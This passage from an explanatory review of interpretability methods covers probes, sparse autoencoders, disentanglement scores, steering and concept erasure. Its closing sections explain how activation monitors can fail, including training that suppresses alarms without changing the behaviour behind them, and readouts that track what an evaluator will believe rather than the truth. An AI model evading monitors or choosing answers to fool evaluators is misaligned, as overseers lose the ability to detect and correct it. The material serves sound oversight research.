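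| Separate processing | Which part of the input contains each concept | The data are biased, or the model also learns the rule |
| Selected datasets | That the selection depended on the intended concepts | The selection followed a different concept |
| Sparse differences | That pairs usually differ in few intended concepts | The concepts always change together |
| Cluster normalisation | That pair averages don't reveal the answer | The clusters follow the answer, or the distraction is faint |
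| Anchoring | Examples of the concept, before training the network | The examples share another property |

For film reviews, separate processing seems to need the least supervision. It needs no labels to rule out Alice's opinion, because the review and her sentence are different parts of the text. A few labels can then select the sentiment readout from a list of candidates, if the list contains it.

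That option is unavailable if A is "the statement is true according to the model" and B is "a human evaluator will judge it true", since both depend on the same statement. To help tell A from B, a pair of statements would have to differ in A but not in B, and a dataset would have to contain more statements that are true according to the model but no more that people believe. Finding either requires some knowledge of where the evaluator goes wrong. Labels on easy questions could not rule out B, however many there were, but one reliable label on a statement the evaluator misjudges would.

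## Does an accurate readout show what the network uses?

When researchers report that a readout has found sentiment in a network, they may mean that the readout predicts whether a review is positive, that it responds only to sentiment, or that the network uses what the readout measures. Accuracy on new examples tests only whether the readout predicts sentiment. To test whether it also responds to other concepts, researchers need inputs that are each labelled for several concepts. To test whether the network uses what the readout measures, they must change or erase what the readout measures and see whether the network's output changes.

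An accurate readout may measure something that no later layer uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the probe causality problem. Distributed alignment search avoids it by scoring directions on their effects, but researchers fit most readouts for accuracy alone.

### Accuracy that comes from correlates

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can detect a concept that never appears in its training data. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, they trained a linear probe on the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without the object that this probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other images without the object. The second probe detected the real objects with 74 percent accuracy on average,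 compared with 81 percent for the first.

The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for probes for sinks and toilets. Some of that similarity arises because one probe was trained using the other's errors. The accuracy is harder to explain this way, and it shows that features that merely accompany an object, such as roads for cars, are enough to detect it most of the time.

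Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further measures, including "hard accuracy" and a segmentation score. Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones. Ordinary probes scored 55 percent, down from 83 percent on unaltered images. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for an object that comes from inside its outline, and ordinary probes scored only 16 percent. Probes trained to match the outlines scored higher on both measures, at 59 and 23 percent, but were only 63 percent accurate on unaltered images. No method exceeded 61 percent on the altered images, so part of the drop may occur because the network handles unnatural images badly.

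The third measure, augmentation robustness, is less useful. It measures how little a probe's score changes when an image is flipped or turned grey. Every method scored above 0.9, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with so many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given change.

### Scoring many features against many concepts

Other measures compare a whole set of features, such as readout scores or sparse autoencoder units, with a set of labelled concepts. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each concept with the feature that correlates with it most strongly, and averages those correlations. It is 1 when every concept has a feature that correlates with it perfectly.

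Disentanglement and completeness describe how concepts are divided among features. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, compute them by predicting every concept from all the features together. Let R_ij be the relative importance of feature i for predicting concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. With K concepts and L features,

D_i = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_K P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σₖ R_ik,

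C_j = 1 + Σᵢ R_ij log_L R_ij.

Disentanglement D_i is 1 when feature i matters for only one concept and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. Completeness C_j is 1 when a single feature is enough to predict concept j and 0 when all features contribute equally. Overall completeness is the average of C_j over concepts. Overall disentanglement is an average of D_i over features that gives more weight to features with more total importance.

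For example, in the earlier two-number activations with the coin-flip Alice, the first entry equals 2A + B and the second equals 2B, so A is half the first entry minus a quarter of the second. Scaling both entries to the same variance gives them relative importances of 0.69 and 0.31.

| | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Importance for A | Importance for B | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
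| First entry | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Second entry | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Completeness | | | 0.11 | 1 | |

The MCC is (0.89 + 1)/2 = 0.95, but the overall disentanglement is 0.48 and the overall completeness is 0.55. The second entry depends only on Alice's verdict, yet it has the low disentanglement score because it is needed to cancel her influence on the first entry when predicting sentiment. Disentanglement therefore measures which features are needed for a prediction, which may differ from what each feature responds to.

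Eastwood and colleagues also score informativeness (how accurately the features predict the concepts) and explicitness (how simple a predictor can make those predictions). Both scores are perfect here. The features match the concepts, apart from order and sign, if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, the predictor is linear, and there are as many features as concepts.

The MCC can rise without any change in the features. If Alice judges nine in ten reviews correctly, the same two entries score 0.99, because a feature that partly tracks her verdict now tracks sentiment better too. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, proved a general version of this for continuous concepts. The MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between concepts approaches 1, even when every feature is a blend. Small samples can also inflate the MCC. In one of their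 simulations, pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many features as examples. They recommend reporting the score of random features alongside the real score.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used these scores in *From Isolation to Entanglement* to compare probes with sparse autoencoders, then tested whether high scores predicted selective steering. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science.

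They could make positive sentiment and the science domain as strongly correlated as they liked by choosing which sentences to include. They picked the best feature for each concept on the training data, then measured its correlation on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. This avoids both problems with the MCC described above.

The sentences went through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The supervised method was a logistic regression probe for each value of each concept. The unsupervised methods included four types of sparse autoencoder:

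- ReLU autoencoders, which penalise total activity
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features
- SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts
- sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations

The probes had clearly higher MCCs than the autoencoders until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Scores for the probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Scores for shift autoencoders started lower than the probes' but stayed level up to a correlation of 1.0. Shift and Top-K autoencoders were generally the best unsupervised methods. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes again did best and dropped sharply once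 the correlation reached 0.9.

The autoencoders had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Most features were useful for predicting only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a readout was limited to a fixed number of features, its performance generally levelled off at about ten, though with ReLU autoencoders it was still improving beyond that. The best single feature for a concept such as "positive sentiment" therefore captures only part of that concept.

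### Steering one feature moves several concepts

High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest activation in training, then used readouts at the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined steering selectivity as the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. This is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks. The columns give the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the autoencoder's training data.

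| Average selectivity | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering moved the targets as intended, but it also moved many unrelated concepts. The sum in the denominator of the selectivity score covers seven to nine concept values, so a score of 0.3 means each unrelated value moved roughly 0.4 times as much as the target. The best single features were much more selective, with scores up to 1.29 for shift autoencoders on Pythia.

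The correlational scores failed to predict this because they test only how a feature is computed from activations, while steering depends on how the feature changes them. In the two-number example, the weights (2, −1) read sentiment perfectly and ignore Alice's verdict, but steering with the same vector can also change the verdict. A negative review that Alice calls positive has activation (1, 2). Adding 0.8 × (2, −1) gives (2.6, 1.2), which the later layers treat as a positive review with a positive verdict. Adding twice as much gives (4.2, 0.4), which changes Alice's verdict too because the second entry is below 1. Adding multiples of the sentiment direction, (2, 0), would never change the verdict. Sparse autoencoders likewise use separate weights to compute a feature and to write it back into the activation.

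Changing one concept can also affect others in later layers. A network trained on ordinary text may have learned that scientific writing is usually neutral in tone, in which case making a text more scientific should also change its sentiment. Some of the side effects could therefore reflect real associations between concepts rather than faulty features.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00, so the side effects did not come from features interacting either. Even when effects are additive, a single feature can change several concepts. For example, if one feature adds 2 to sentiment and 1 to tense, and another adds 1 to sentiment and 3 to tense, steering both adds exactly 3 to sentiment and 4 to tense, even though each feature changes both concepts.

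Choosing features by their effect on the output didn't help either. Earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept mostly differ from those that control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen by gradients. The effects became larger but slightly less selective.

The steering tests measured changes with other readouts, which could themselves respond to correlates of their concepts, especially on activations pushed far outside their normal range. The tests also covered only autoencoder features, so they don't show whether the more accurate supervised probes would steer more selectively.

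### Nearly orthogonal features

One possible remedy is to make the features' directions nearly perpendicular. The directions (2, 0) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.45, so if both are scaled to length 1, pushing the activation one unit along the first also raises the reading along the second by 0.45. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves that, in a simplified linear model, the average squared overlap between directions limits how much an intervention's result can differ from the intended result.

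They then trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty on this overlap, inserted each into Gemma 2 2B after layer 13, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. To test the features, they took problems containing a man's name and replaced the feature for that name with the feature for another name. Over 3,960 swaps, the model wrote the new name 74.9 percent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 percent with no penalty. Its accuracy on the maths stayed about the same.

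The gain in successful swaps is clear, but the evidence for isolation is weaker. The answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the character's name, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so unchanged accuracy is an easy test to pass. The share of the original wording that survived a swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and it fell with the two weaker penalties. The method also retrains the network, so researchers can't use it to find out what an existing network uses.

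### Erasing what a readout measures

Erasure is an older test of whether a network relies on a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear probe to BERT's activations, removed the directions it used from all of them, and repeated this until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words that were visible in its input. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

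| Accuracy (%) | Probe | Words, nothing erased | Words, concept erased | Words, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect where phrases began, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only in earlier layers. Erasing part-of-speech information did hurt performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt performance.

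The last row shows the method's main weakness. Erasing grammatical relations required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful. The two-number example has the same problem. Removing the direction (2, −1) leaves a single number proportional to 0, 2, 5 or 7, and a threshold at 1 still gets sentiment right in three of the four cases. Removing the remaining direction completely erases sentiment, but also Alice's verdict.

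More recent work erases smaller parts of a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

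When Tiwari and colleagues erased features that appeared on both lists, between 13 and 27 percent of answers changed, depending on how many features they erased. Erasing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and erasing random features changed 1 percent. The gap shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the rest. Erasing features chosen for both their activity and their match with the probe changed 17.6 percent of answers. A large weight on a rarely active feature contributes little to the probe's output, so a list of the largest weights can be a poor guide even to what the probe measures.

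Whether a network uses information can also depend on the layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, to count up to ten objects. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from a patch containing an object, but replacing that patch's activation with one from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on these patches, yet the same swap could change the answer from one to two. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use an activation.

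Whether a network uses what a readout finds also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear readouts could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but the same directions only weakly controlled its predictions. Two Llama models did relatively well on both tests. Reliance can also change during training without a fall in the readout's accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the training loss of Pythia-1B responded to changes along a probe's directions. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while the probe's performance rose and levelled off.

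### Readouts used only for monitoring

A readout used only as a monitor doesn't need to be causal. Accuracy is the right test for it, as long as the test inputs resemble the ones it will be used on. For example, a website that sorts reviews by sentiment needs correct outputs, whether or not later layers use the direction that supplies them. Similarly, Huang and Chang's final-layer patches would be a good place to read the count, even though changing them has no effect.

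The reply fails when a correlate that the readout relied on stops tracking the concept, as happened when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed the backgrounds. It also fails if someone uses the readout to correct the network. When Tiwari and colleagues erased 16 shared features from the truth probe, 90 answers changed. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so the intervention controlled the model's answers without making the model more honest.

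Further training could also make a monitor unreliable. If the network doesn't use the information that the monitor reads, training can remove that information without hurting performance, much as erasing phrase boundaries did not harm BERT. Training that penalised alarms could then stop the alarms without changing the behaviour they were meant to detect. Hiding information that the network needs should be harder. None of these experiments trained a network against a monitor, so they don't test this argument.

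A readout can pass a causal test and still read the wrong concept, such as what a human evaluator will believe instead of what is true according to the model. Suppose the network uses its prediction of the evaluator's judgement to choose its answers. Steering along the readout's direction will then change those answers, and the readout will look both accurate and causal to anyone who relies on the evaluator's labels.
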